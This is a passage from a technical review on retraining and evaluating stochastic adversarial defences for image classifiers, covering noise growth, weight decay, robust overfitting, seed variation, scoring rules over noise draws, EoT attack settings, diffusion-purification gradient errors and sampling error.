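WCA-Net's noise tends to grow. Its loss contains the term $-\sum_i \ln(w_i^{T}\Sigma w_i)$. With ten classes, doubling the noise's standard deviation lowers this term by $10\ln 4 \approx 13.9$, however large the noise already is. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a classification loss of only about 2.3. The network can also avoid much of the harm from noise by making its features larger.

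Weight decay limits the growth. The total variance of the noise is $\|L\|^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the matrix $L$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $r$, weight decay $\lambda$ and $C$ classes, and leaving out the classification loss, each step changes it by about

$$\Delta\|L\|^2 \approx 4r\big(C-\lambda\|L\|^2\big).$$

For CIFAR-10, Eustratiadis and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001. With these settings, the total variance would stop growing at $C/\lambda = 100{,}000$. But it rises by at most 0.4 per step, or about 156 per epoch with batches of 128, so it would take hundreds of epochs to approach that limit. Momentum would speed up this growth and the classification loss would slow it. Still, the noise in a retrained WCA-Net probably depends on when training stops, and the paper doesn't give the number of epochs.

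SE-SNN is easier to control in this respect, because its penalty disappears once the noise passes a set threshold.

### What to log during training

The most useful record is the noise scale of every layer after every epoch, because an average over layers can mislead. In PNI's successful run, the 20 scales average 0.064, and one layer accounts for 60% of the total. In the failed run, in which He and colleagues switched the noise off while generating training examples, the average is more than four times as large, at 0.295, but almost all of the noise is in a single layer.

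For L2P and WCA-Net, the noise should be logged relative to the size of the activations it is added to, because a standard deviation of 2 is large for features that vary by 1 but small for features that vary by 50. PNI's noise scale is already relative to the spread of the layer's values.

Logging clean accuracy with the noise on and off also helps. A large gap means the noise is disrupting classification, but a small one is harder to interpret, since the working PNI network had a gap of only 0.6 points. Robust accuracy on a few hundred validation images, again with the noise on and off, is a better test of whether the noise has any effect, but it takes more compute.

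### Settings that affect any adversarially trained network

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings behind 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. The methods used 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and three different values of weight decay. Pang, Yang and colleagues then trained deterministic networks, varying one setting at a time. The table gives some of their results under a ten-step PGD attack. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network, several times larger than ResNet-18.

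| Change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WRN-34-10 | 85.87% → 86.07% | 49.45% → 56.60% |
| Batch size from 128 to 512 | WRN-34-10 | 86.07% → 86.29% | 56.60% → 50.17% |
| Same, with learning rate raised to match | WRN-34-10 | 86.07% → 86.47% | 56.60% → 55.49% |
| Optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam | ResNet-18 | 82.52% → 83.20% | 53.58% → 48.87% |
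| Batch normalisation from training to evaluation mode | WRN-34-10 | 86.07% → 87.38% | 56.60% → 56.04% |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate over the first 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | 82.52% → 82.45% | 53.58% → 53.43% |

Clean accuracy changes by less than 1.5 points in every row, even where robust accuracy changes by seven. Matching the published clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model was retrained correctly.

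**Weight decay** has the largest effect in the table, but the size of the effect varies by method. With two faster versions of adversarial training, Pang and colleagues gained only about one point by raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005. They warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or training methods, and they tested no stochastic defences. For WCA-Net, by the formula above, the higher value would also reduce the upper limit on the noise's standard deviation by a factor of about 2.2.

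Pang and colleagues ran one experiment that is close to a retraining study. They used released code to retrain TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and altered images. The released TRADES checkpoint has 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With the original weight decay but their own, longer training schedule, the retrained model reached 51.85%. Raising the weight decay to 0.0005 gave 54.64%. Weight decay, which many papers mention only in an appendix, therefore determined whether the retrained model was less or more robust than the original.

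**Batch normalisation** rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode, and running averages from earlier batches in evaluation mode. Developers differ over which mode to use when generating adversarial examples for training. Pang and colleagues tried both on six kinds of network. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points. They recommend evaluation mode because training mode mixes statistics from half-finished adversarial examples into the running averages. Evaluation mode is riskier for a stochastic defence, however, because it may also turn off the noise.

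**The training attack** can also change unnoticed. Pang and colleagues tested a method that stops the attack early on some training images. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52%, while robust accuracy fell by about one point under PGD and about two under AutoAttack. A retrainer who uses fewer attack steps to save time may see a similar pattern, with higher clean accuracy and only slightly lower robust accuracy under a weak attack.

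**Network names** are a less obvious source of error. ResNet-20 sounds larger than ResNet-18, but in the L2P paper ResNet-20 has 0.27 million parameters and ResNet-18 has 11.2 million. L2P's robust accuracy is 51.13% on ResNet-20 and 56.06% on ResNet-18. PNI's robust accuracy under an EoT attack also depends on which version is used. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* reports 44.50% with one noise scale per layer, 42.62% with one per channel and 48.00% with one per element, using ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The difference is larger for WCA-Net. Under PGD, a version with independent noise reached 55.9% and the standard version, which has correlated noise, reached 71.4%, although their clean accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

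These settings also affect the baseline that a defence has to beat. Jeddi and colleagues report 43.9% robust accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on ResNet-18, with a weight decay of 0.0001. Pang and colleagues got 53.58% on a ResNet-18 with a weight decay of 0.0005, even though their attack used more steps and five restarts. The models aren't fully comparable, because Jeddi and colleagues' model has about three points more clean accuracy. But most of L2P's 12-point lead over ordinary adversarial training could disappear if someone retrained the baseline with better settings.

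### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Training for more epochs can lower robust accuracy in adversarial training, although it seldom does much harm in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Madry and colleagues, training for 200 epochs and lowering the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set rose to 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. The loss on adversarial training images kept falling during this decline, so the network was fitting the training images more closely at the expense of new ones. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

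The choice of checkpoint alone caused the 8.2-point loss, since both models came from the same training run. The gap was 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100, and 22.8 on ImageNet, though robust accuracy on ImageNet swung widely in the last few epochs.

Rice and colleagues tried several smoother learning-rate schedules. All of them led to overfitting, and none reached as high a peak robust accuracy as the step schedule, which lowers the rate in sudden drops. Someone who replaces a step schedule with a smooth one when retraining may therefore get a slightly less robust model, even if they use the best checkpoint.

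They also ran the public TRADES code. Their best checkpoint reached 55.9% robust accuracy, fairly close to the published 56.6%, but accuracy had fallen to 49.4% by the end of training. The original program stops one epoch after the learning rate drops. Someone who ran it for longer, perhaps expecting a better model, would end up about seven points short and might blame the method.

Pang and colleagues found that networks with low weight decay overfit earlier, but this doesn't fully explain why they are less robust. Even when the team lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, these networks were less robust than the one with a weight decay of 0.0005.

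Choosing the checkpoint with the best test accuracy can inflate the result, because it uses the test set to make a training decision. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 training images as a validation set and choosing the checkpoint that did best on those. With a version of ResNet-18, that checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only slightly below the 53.3% of the checkpoint with the best test result.

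It isn't clear how far robust overfitting affects stochastic defences. He et al. argue that noise reduces overfitting, so the decline in robust accuracy could be smaller, but PNI's noise may shrink during the same epochs, which would make the decline larger. Ordinary networks start to lose robust accuracy when the learning rate is first lowered. L2P first lowers it at epoch 150, and its final model comes 200 epochs later, at epoch 350.

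The validation score of a stochastic defence also varies with the noise draws, so the checkpoint with the highest of 350 scores is chosen partly by luck. If the validation attack doesn't average over noise, the highest score may go to the checkpoint whose gradients mislead the attack most, rather than to the most robust one. It is safer to save a checkpoint every few epochs, retest the candidates on the validation images with a stronger attack, and report results for both the final model and the chosen one.

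### A large deterministic model that came out 3.7 points lower

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to measure how much robust accuracy improves with more computing power. One of their set-ups copied a 2021 model by Gowal and colleagues, which had a published robust accuracy of 63.58% under AutoAttack, but the copy reached 59.92%.

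The retraining matched the original's main settings. It used the same network, WideResNet-70-16, which has 266 million parameters, with the same activation function (GELU). Training used TRADES with ten attack steps for 400 epochs, and the same million synthetic images were added to the training data. Like the original, the retraining used a running average of the weights over training steps instead of the latest weights.

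The team wrote their own training program, starting from timm, a general library of image models. They added each component from its description in the papers and also looked at the released code. They followed advice from the developer of another reimplementation, such as leaving the batch-normalisation statistics unchanged while generating adversarial examples. When the result came out low, they rechecked the code, architecture and settings but couldn't find the cause.

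Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the original method may be brittle, meaning it depends on small details of the training set-up. This is plausible, given how much robust accuracy changed in Pang and colleagues' experiments. But an undiscovered mistake in the new program would produce the same result, and Debenedetti and colleagues accept that an exact reproduction may be possible. Running the original program on their computers would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

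Neither explanation involves noise in the model. The network was deterministic and both figures come from AutoAttack, so the measurement is an unlikely cause of the gap. Since careful people with plenty of computing power can get a gap of three or four points with an ordinary network, a similar gap in a retrained stochastic defence need not come from its noise.

In their other results, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference to robust accuracy when training used no synthetic images. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA-Net all used the standard CIFAR-10 training set without synthetic images, so their robust accuracy may be more sensitive to the loss and weight averaging.

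The team ran each experiment once and reported no confidence intervals. Training one of the largest networks for 400 epochs took more than 16 days on a machine with four Nvidia V100 GPUs.

### How much two runs of the same program differ

In a stochastic defence, the training seed fixes the noise draws as well as the other random choices. But the same seed doesn't give matching runs in two different programs. A program with an extra noise layer draws more random numbers, which can shift every later draw from the same generator.

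Even the same program with the same seed may give different results on a GPU. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. They round the result of each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and over thousands of training steps these small differences can grow into a visibly different model. PyTorch has an option to use only repeatable operations, but they are often slower.

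Software versions can also change the result, because a new release of PyTorch or the GPU libraries it uses may compute the same operation differently or change a default setting. Jeddi and colleagues used PyTorch 1.2, so retraining with a current version may not produce the same weights, even from the same seed.

These effects seem small for a well-behaved deterministic network. Pang and colleagues trained their improved TRADES model with five seeds and got a mean robust accuracy of 53.94% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. With a slightly smaller attack limit (0.031 instead of 8/255), the mean was 54.28% and the standard deviation 0.24 points. Even with a standard deviation of 0.24, two single runs would rarely differ by more than about 0.7 points.

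If the model that Debenedetti and colleagues retrained varies by a similar amount, seeds can't explain their 3.66-point gap. But the spread across five runs of one method is weak evidence about other methods, and a stochastic defence may vary more because its noise scales can settle at different levels. Only training the defence several times would show how much it varies.

### What the ± in a results table covers

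Many papers on robust accuracy print a ± after each result, but it can describe different kinds of variation. Pang and colleagues calculate it over five separately trained models, while Rice and colleagues calculate it over the last five epochs of one run. He and colleagues give a mean and standard deviation over "5 trials" because both PNI and PGD are random. This suggests that they tested one trained model five times, but they don't say so.

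Jeddi and colleagues don't explain their ± values, beyond mentioning the randomness of the methods. For undefended and ordinary adversarially trained networks, they report a ± for accuracy under PGD but none for clean accuracy. A deterministic network with fixed weights always gets the same clean accuracy, while its accuracy under PGD can vary because the attack has a random start. Five newly trained networks would differ in clean accuracy too. So for these models, at least, the ± probably covers only repeated tests of the same trained network.

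The same paper has a much stranger set of figures for Adv-BNN, a defence that learns a probability distribution for each weight and draws new weights for each prediction. Jeddi and colleagues compared it with L2P on eight networks, including these five:

| Network | Clean accuracy of Adv-BNN | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 65.76 ± 5.92% | 44.95 ± 1.21% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 65.58 ± 0.42% | 28.07 ± 1.11% |
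| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 79.03 ± 0.04% | 53.46 ± 0.06% |
| ResNet-32 | 62.95 ± 5.63% | 54.62 ± 0.06% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.15 ± 0.06% | 53.62 ± 0.06% |

The spread of clean accuracy is 5.92 points on ResNet-20, about 100 times as large as on ResNet-18. Repeated tests of one model are unlikely to produce a spread that large. If the test program draws new weights for each batch of 128 images, a test on 10,000 images averages over 79 draws. Even if every batch were classified entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard deviation of that average would be only about 5.3 points. Either the program used one draw of weights for many more images, or the figure covers separate training runs that reached very different accuracies.

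The second row of the table, however, suggests that the ± comes from testing one trained network several times. The network that is 1.5 times as wide has far lower robust accuracy than both the narrower and the wider one, which looks like a training run that went wrong. If the ± covered several training runs, all of them would have had to go wrong by nearly the same amount. A single bad run is a simpler explanation. The ± may therefore mean different things in different rows.

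The full comparison also shows signs of copying errors. The same accuracy under PGD, 54.62 ± 0.06%, appears six times, for both Adv-BNN and L2P on ResNet-32, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56. For Adv-BNN on ResNet-32, this is higher than the 50.29% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. Elsewhere in the paper, L2P's robust accuracy on ResNet-56 is 54.84 ± 0.10%.

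The table is hard to use as a reference for retraining Adv-BNN. New ResNet-20 models with 60% and 71% clean accuracy would both be within one standard deviation of the published mean. The small spread on ResNet-18 isn't much more helpful, because ± 0.06 may not measure variation between training runs. Retrainers can avoid the same problem in their own reports by listing the result of each training run separately, with the number of tests used to obtain it.

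## Measuring the retrained model: noise draws and attack settings

The same retrained weights of a stochastic defence can have several robust accuracies. One reason is that evaluators use different rules for scoring an attacked image that the model classifies correctly on only some noise draws.

Suppose a model classifies every attacked image correctly on 70% of noise draws. The table shows its robust accuracy under four rules.

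| Scoring rule | What counts as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | The model is right on one draw | about 70% |
| Average | Each image earns the share of draws that are right | 70% |
| Majority vote | The most common answer over many draws is right | nearly 100% |
| Worst case over five draws | The model is right on all five draws | 0.7⁵, about 17% |

A majority vote gives 84% with five draws and 98% with 25. Some evaluators instead average the model's numerical outputs over the draws and pick the class with the highest average. This often gives the same answer as a majority vote, but a few very confident draws can outweigh the rest.

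The average doesn't determine the other scores. If the model gets 70% of the images right on every draw and the other 30% wrong on every draw, every rule in the table gives 70%. The average is also 70% if the model gets half of the images right on every draw and the other half right on 40% of draws, but if it gives the same wrong answer for an image each time it fails, the majority vote and the worst case both give about 50%. An evaluator who saves the result of every draw for every image can calculate all of these scores later.

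### Choosing a scoring rule

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) scored the DiffPure defence under two of these rules, using ten draws for each of 512 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images from noise step by step. An ordinary network then classifies the result. Under a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 52.73% on average and 31.05% in the worst case. If every image had the same 52.73% chance of being classified correctly on each draw, only about 0.2% would be classified correctly on all ten, so the images must differ widely in how often the model gets them right.

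Worst-case scoring also lowered clean accuracy, from 90.98% to 76.56%. The worst-case robust accuracy of 31.05% should therefore be compared with 76.56%, because comparing it with 90.98% would attribute to the attack errors that the noise causes by itself.

The right rule depends on how people will use the model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a login system, where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, note that such a system may block the attacker after ten attempts or so, while a spammer can often retry without limit. With unlimited attempts, even a small error rate per draw eventually lets the attacker through. *DiffBreak* recommends classifying by majority vote, which makes the answer more stable but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. For someone checking a published figure,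 the best rule to start with is the original paper's, because any other rule changes the measurement as well as the model.

Single-draw results can't replace a worst-case test. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the worst case over $M$ draws requires at least $M$ draws per image. For example, if the model classifies an image correctly on 70% of draws, the chance that it is correct on all of ten independent draws is about 3%. If we take one draw and assume the other nine would give the same result, our estimate of that chance averages 70%.

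The timing of the test also matters. According to Kassis and colleagues, the worst-case rule in *DiffHammer* tests the image after every attack step. Suppose a model errs on 1% of draws whatever the attacker does. Ten draws would produce at least one error on about 10% of images, but ten draws after each of 100 steps would do so on almost every image. If an error at any step counts as a successful attack, the model looks far weaker than it would in a test of the final image alone. An attacker who has the model can run such trials privately, but the deployed model will draw new noise, so an image that worked once may fail the next time. It is safer to finish the attack, then score the final image on fresh draws.

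### How many draws the attacker and the defender use

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) argue that the number of draws matters more for the attack than for the prediction. They define the prediction as the model's average output over a set of draws. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ from one set of draws, and the model classifies the altered image with another set.

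For a linear model that classifies the clean image correctly on both sets, the altered image keeps its correct label $y$ exactly when, for every wrong class $c$,

$$\frac{f^{I}_y(x)-f^{I}_c(x)}{\big\|\nabla_x\big(f^{I}_y(x)-f^{I}_c(x)\big)\big\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c} > \|\delta\|_2 .$$

$f^I$ is the average output over the defender's draws, so the numerator is the correct class's lead over class $c$. The denominator is the rate at which the attack reduces that lead. It depends on the angle $\alpha_c$ between the attack and the direction that would reduce the lead fastest. At 60 degrees, the attacker has to move the image twice as far as at zero degrees. At 90 degrees or more, the attack can't reduce the lead.

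More draws make the attack's direction less random, which tends to reduce the angle. Even infinitely many draws wouldn't reduce it to zero, because the model's own draws still vary at prediction time. Real networks aren't linear, but the condition predicted robust accuracy well for small perturbations when Däubener and Fischer checked it on 100 FashionMNIST clothing images.

They also varied the number of draws used for each prediction. The attack took one step, using a gradient averaged over 100 draws, and they repeated each test ten times. The table gives robust accuracy for two of their six networks, one that uses dropout for noise and one that draws its weights from a learned distribution.

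| Draws per prediction | Dropout network (CIFAR-10) | Random-weight network (FashionMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.18 ± 0.70% | 44.67 ± 1.19% |
| 5 | 47.00 ± 0.38% | 47.08 ± 0.73% |
| 10 | 47.01 ± 0.33% | 47.23 ± 0.62% |
| 100 | 47.02 ± 0.20% | 47.96 ± 0.24% |

The dropout network's accuracy barely changed, while the random-weight network gained about three points. Däubener and Fischer explain that extra prediction draws reduce the angle, which helps the attacker, but also shorten the gradient of the average output, which helps the defender. On average, the two effects cancel in the denominator.

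This argument applies to averages, so accuracy on individual images can still change a lot. Suppose the correct class's lead is normally distributed across draws. If the model averages ten draws, an image it classifies correctly on 70% of single draws will be right about 95% of the time, and one that starts at 30% will fall to about 5%. A test set with equal numbers of both would score 50% either way. For a noisy defence with an uneven mix of such images, the number of prediction draws could change the score considerably. Running the test with one, ten and 100 draws would show whether it does.

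### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

Attack steps and EoT draws both require gradient computations, so attacks are easiest to compare when they use the same total number of these computations. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared attacks this way in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, which studies defences that randomly transform an image before the model classifies it. Against random rotation, ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both made the model misclassify every image.

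Gao and colleagues then repeated earlier attacks on five published defences with EoT switched off, adjusting the number of steps and the step size. The original attacks had succeeded on 100% of images, and the versions without EoT succeeded on 96.1% to 100%. Against one defence, 200 gradient computations worked as well as the original 30,000.

EoT helped more when the noise was stronger. In one test, the defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images, and the attacker aimed for a specific wrong class. Using 1,000 gradient computations in total, an attack with 100 steps of ten noise draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each. Gao and colleagues scored these attacks by a majority vote over 500 predictions.

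Many steps can partly replace EoT. Suppose that for one colour value, the gradient's mean is a tenth of its standard deviation across draws. A single draw then has the correct sign 54% of the time, the mean of 16 draws 66% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws 84% of the time. An attack with one draw per step therefore moves almost at random, but its slight tendency in the right direction can add up over many steps.

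This works only if the steps are small. With a limit of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, a colour value can cross its whole permitted range in about six steps, so its final position depends mainly on the last few gradients. With a step size of 1/255, crossing takes 16 steps, and the attack averages over more gradients. Gao and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 in one of their attacks without EoT. If robust accuracy stops falling when an evaluator adds steps without reducing the step size, the attack may still not have reached its full strength.

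Random restarts can make a stochastic model seem less robust than it is. Evaluators often run PGD from several random starting points and count the model as wrong if any run succeeds. Each run also tests the model on a new noise draw, which can cause an error even if the attack is no stronger. If the model classifies the image from each run correctly on 70% of draws, testing five runs once each will lower its expected score to 17%, even if the extra runs found nothing better. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the image with the highest loss, averaged over many draws, and then scoring only that image on new draws.

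EoT usually averages the gradients of the losses from separate noise draws, while Däubener and Fischer take the gradient of the loss of the average output. The two are the same for a linear loss, such as the correct class's lead over one chosen wrong class, but not for cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the correct class's probability. The gradient of cross-entropy is $-\nabla p/p$. Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 on one draw and 0.1 on another, and that it changes equally fast on both. Averaging the gradients gives nine times as much weight to the draw with $p=0.1$, on which the model is probably wrong already. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm weights both draws equally, which may suit an attack on a model that averages its outputs.

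Another weakness of cross-entropy is that its gradient can become too small to use when the model is extremely confident. Däubener and Fischer found very confident predictions in two of their networks, so they also ran attacks using the raw class scores, before the network converts them to probabilities.

### Averaging over nearby images

The attack in the 2022 paper by Eustratiadis and colleagues, which lowered the robust accuracy of all four retrained defences, averages over nearby images as well as over noise draws. They base it on the Weierstrass transform, which smooths a function by averaging it over normally distributed shifts. Applied to the loss, it gives

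$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\mathcal{L}(h_\theta(x+\eta),c)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The attack estimates the gradient of this smoothed loss from $m$ shifted copies of the image and $n$ noise draws for each copy:

$$\omega=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(h^{j}_\theta(x+\eta_i),c\big).$$

PGD then uses the sign of $\omega$ as usual. The shifted copies only help to choose the direction, so they may lie outside the permitted region.

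The two averages differ, for example, on the one-dimensional loss $x+0.05\sin(100x)$, which rises overall but has small ripples. Its slope, $1+5\cos(100x)$, is negative at about 44% of points. If the ripples are a fixed part of the loss, averaging over noise draws at one point leaves them unchanged, and the attacker often steps the wrong way. Averaging over shifts with $\sigma=0.05$ multiplies the ripples by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$, or about 0.000004, so the slope is almost exactly 1 everywhere. Because ripples can occur without noise in the model, averaging over shifts can also work against deterministic networks, where EoT has nothing to average.

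If $\sigma$, the size of the shifts, is too small, there is hardly any smoothing, and if it is too large, the copies have little to do with the original image. Eustratiadis and colleagues chose 0.05 for "normalized images", which leaves some doubt about the scale. This equals nearly 13 of the 255 levels if colour values run from 0 to 1, but only about three if it applies after the usual CIFAR-10 normalisation. Someone repeating the attack should check the scale in the code before concluding that smoothing doesn't help.

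With $m=n=16$, the attack computes 256 gradients per step, so 100 steps take 25,600 for every batch, 16 times as many as EoT alone. Eustratiadis and colleagues tried up to 32 shifts and 32 draws, and averaging over both worked better than averaging over either alone. That supports their view that the two averages serve different purposes. But a comparison using equal computation would test the combination of 16 and 16 against EoT with 256 draws, which was outside the range they tried.

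### Defences that randomly transform the image

Developers usually train a random-transformation defence on transformed images so that it still classifies clean images well. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes much of the defence's protection. If a network learns to ignore the transformations completely, they no longer affect its predictions or hinder the attack.

They prove a version of this for a simple two-class problem. Each input is a single number, normally distributed around $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign, and the defence first adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker can shift the input by up to $\epsilon$. For $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, their formulas give these results:

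| Stage | Clean accuracy | Still correct after the attack, among inputs correct before it | Robust accuracy over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted classifier with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

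Gao and colleagues use the measure in the third column, where the random shift improves robustness at first and the improvement disappears as the classifier adapts. Over all inputs, the defence never does better than no defence. It looks better in the third column only because that measure excludes the inputs that the noise has already caused the classifier to misclassify.

Gao and colleagues calculate attack success rates only on images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. If clean accuracy is 80% and an untargeted attack succeeds on 40% of those images, robust accuracy is 48%. A retrainer who simply subtracts the success rate from 100% would get 60%, and could find a 12-point gap between identical models.

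Their experiments with real networks followed the same pattern. They tested BaRT on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using up to six of its usual 25 kinds of transformation. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Mahmood and colleagues trained two copies of BaRT, and the one with higher clean accuracy may therefore have got less protection from the randomness, although its clean accuracy also allowed higher robust accuracy.

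Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner broke BaRT in 2022, three years after its publication, with an attack designed for it. According to Gao and colleagues, this took so long because BaRT is complicated. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues write in a shorter account for general readers, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, that they can't find evidence that such defences work against white-box attackers. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which adds noise to prove a minimum level of robustness. PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA-Net weren't part of these experiments and mostly put their noise inside the network, so it isn't clear how far the conclusion applies to them.

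### Gradient errors and scoring rules in diffusion purification

DiffPure's published robust accuracy has fallen repeatedly since 2022. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, summarise the main figures for CIFAR-10:

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper: AutoAttack with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| PGD with EoT and full gradients | 46.84% |
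| *ADBM*, a later purification paper | 45.83% |
| Attacker knows the exact noise that the model will use | 16.8% |

DiffPure denoises an image in dozens of steps, each with a pass through a large network, and storing every intermediate result for the gradient takes too much memory. Its developers therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving another equation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned this choice because the method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) reports that Lee and Kim's own approximation also falls short of the full gradient. Checkpointing, a slower alternative, saves a few intermediate results and recomputes the others. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that attacks using exact gradients from checkpointing, with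 PGD in place of AutoAttack, gave DiffPure and a related defence, GDMP, lower scores than their developers had claimed.

Kassis and colleagues found faults in the checkpointing programs too. A software library rounded the time of each denoising step, so programs that ignored the rounding recomputed the steps at slightly different times. Defences such as GDMP use the original image to guide the denoising, and earlier programs left this guidance out of the gradient. AutoAttack processes EoT draws one after another, so using many draws is very slow. Kassis and colleagues wrote a program that processes the draws in parallel and can use up to 128 for CIFAR-10.

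With corrected gradients and single-draw scoring, *DiffBreak* lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, from the 62.11% an earlier team had reported. It used ten attack steps, where earlier work had used up to 100. In a separate test with ten draws per image, the worst-case score was 17.19% and the majority-vote score was 39.45%. The defence was the same, so this 22-point gap comes mainly from the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues had reported a worst-case score of 31.05% for PGD on DiffPure, 14 points higher under the same rule. The gradients therefore probably matter as well, although the two teams used different attacks and test images. The table in *DiffBreak* has Wang and colleagues' PGD results for DiffPure and GDMP the wrong way round, so their own paper is the better source for those figures.

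The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% in the worst case over 128 draws and 25.78% by majority vote. The worst-case figure overstates the effect of the gradient error because 128 draws is a very strict test, but even the lenient majority vote gives a score 67 points below the original.

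Wang and colleagues explain weak attacks on purification differently. They think noise draws often have different weaknesses, so an average gradient may not point towards any of them. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives those draws more weight. It lowered DiffPure's average robust accuracy from 52.73% under PGD to 42.54%. Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make this weighting unnecessary. In their majority-vote tests, the weighted attack did only 1.17 points (three of 256 images) better than the standard attack on DiffPure, and 8.59 points worse on GDMP. In their worst-case test on DiffPure, however, it did seven points (18 images) better. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but 18 images is somewhat more than chance would usually produce, so the weighting may still help when one error is enough for the attack to succeed.

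Yuezhang and Wei measured how noise affected one purifier's robust accuracy, which was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EoT. When they fixed the noise to the same values during the attack and the test, accuracy fell to 23.7%. They regard 23.7% as the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to noise misleading the attack.

That interpretation gives the attacker more than the usual white-box threat model allows, because the attacker normally has to choose a perturbation before the model draws its noise. For noise $\xi$, even perfect attacks would satisfy

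$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\min_{\delta}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\xi(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f_\xi(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big].$$

The left side is the score when the attacker knows the noise, and the right side is the score when the noise is fresh. Suppose there are two equally likely draws, and each has a perturbation that fools the model on that draw but not on the other. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who must guess succeeds half the time. Part of the gap between 23.7% and 59.3% could therefore remain however strong the attack is. The fixed-noise test is still useful for finding broken gradients, and it is the correct measure if an attacker can predict the model's random numbers.

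Retrainers can check their gradient code by fixing the noise, shifting an image slightly in a random direction, and comparing the change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts. Standard libraries can compute gradients directly for PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA-Net, so this check matters less for them than for diffusion purifiers.

### Sampling error

A robust accuracy from a limited number of test images is only an estimate of the accuracy on all such images. If the score is $p$ and the test uses $N$ images with one draw each, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

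$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

| Test images | Margin for a score near 50% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points |
| 512 | ± 4.3 points |
| 256 | ± 6.1 points |

Evaluators often use small samples because the attacks take so much compute. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues used 512 from CIFAR-10, and Kassis and colleagues used 256 from each of their two datasets. These samples are large enough to show that a score has fallen from 92% to 26%, but too small to confirm a gap of three or four points between an original model and a retrained one. If two models score near 50% and are tested on separate images, each needs about 1,400 images for the margin of error on their difference to be ±3.7 points.

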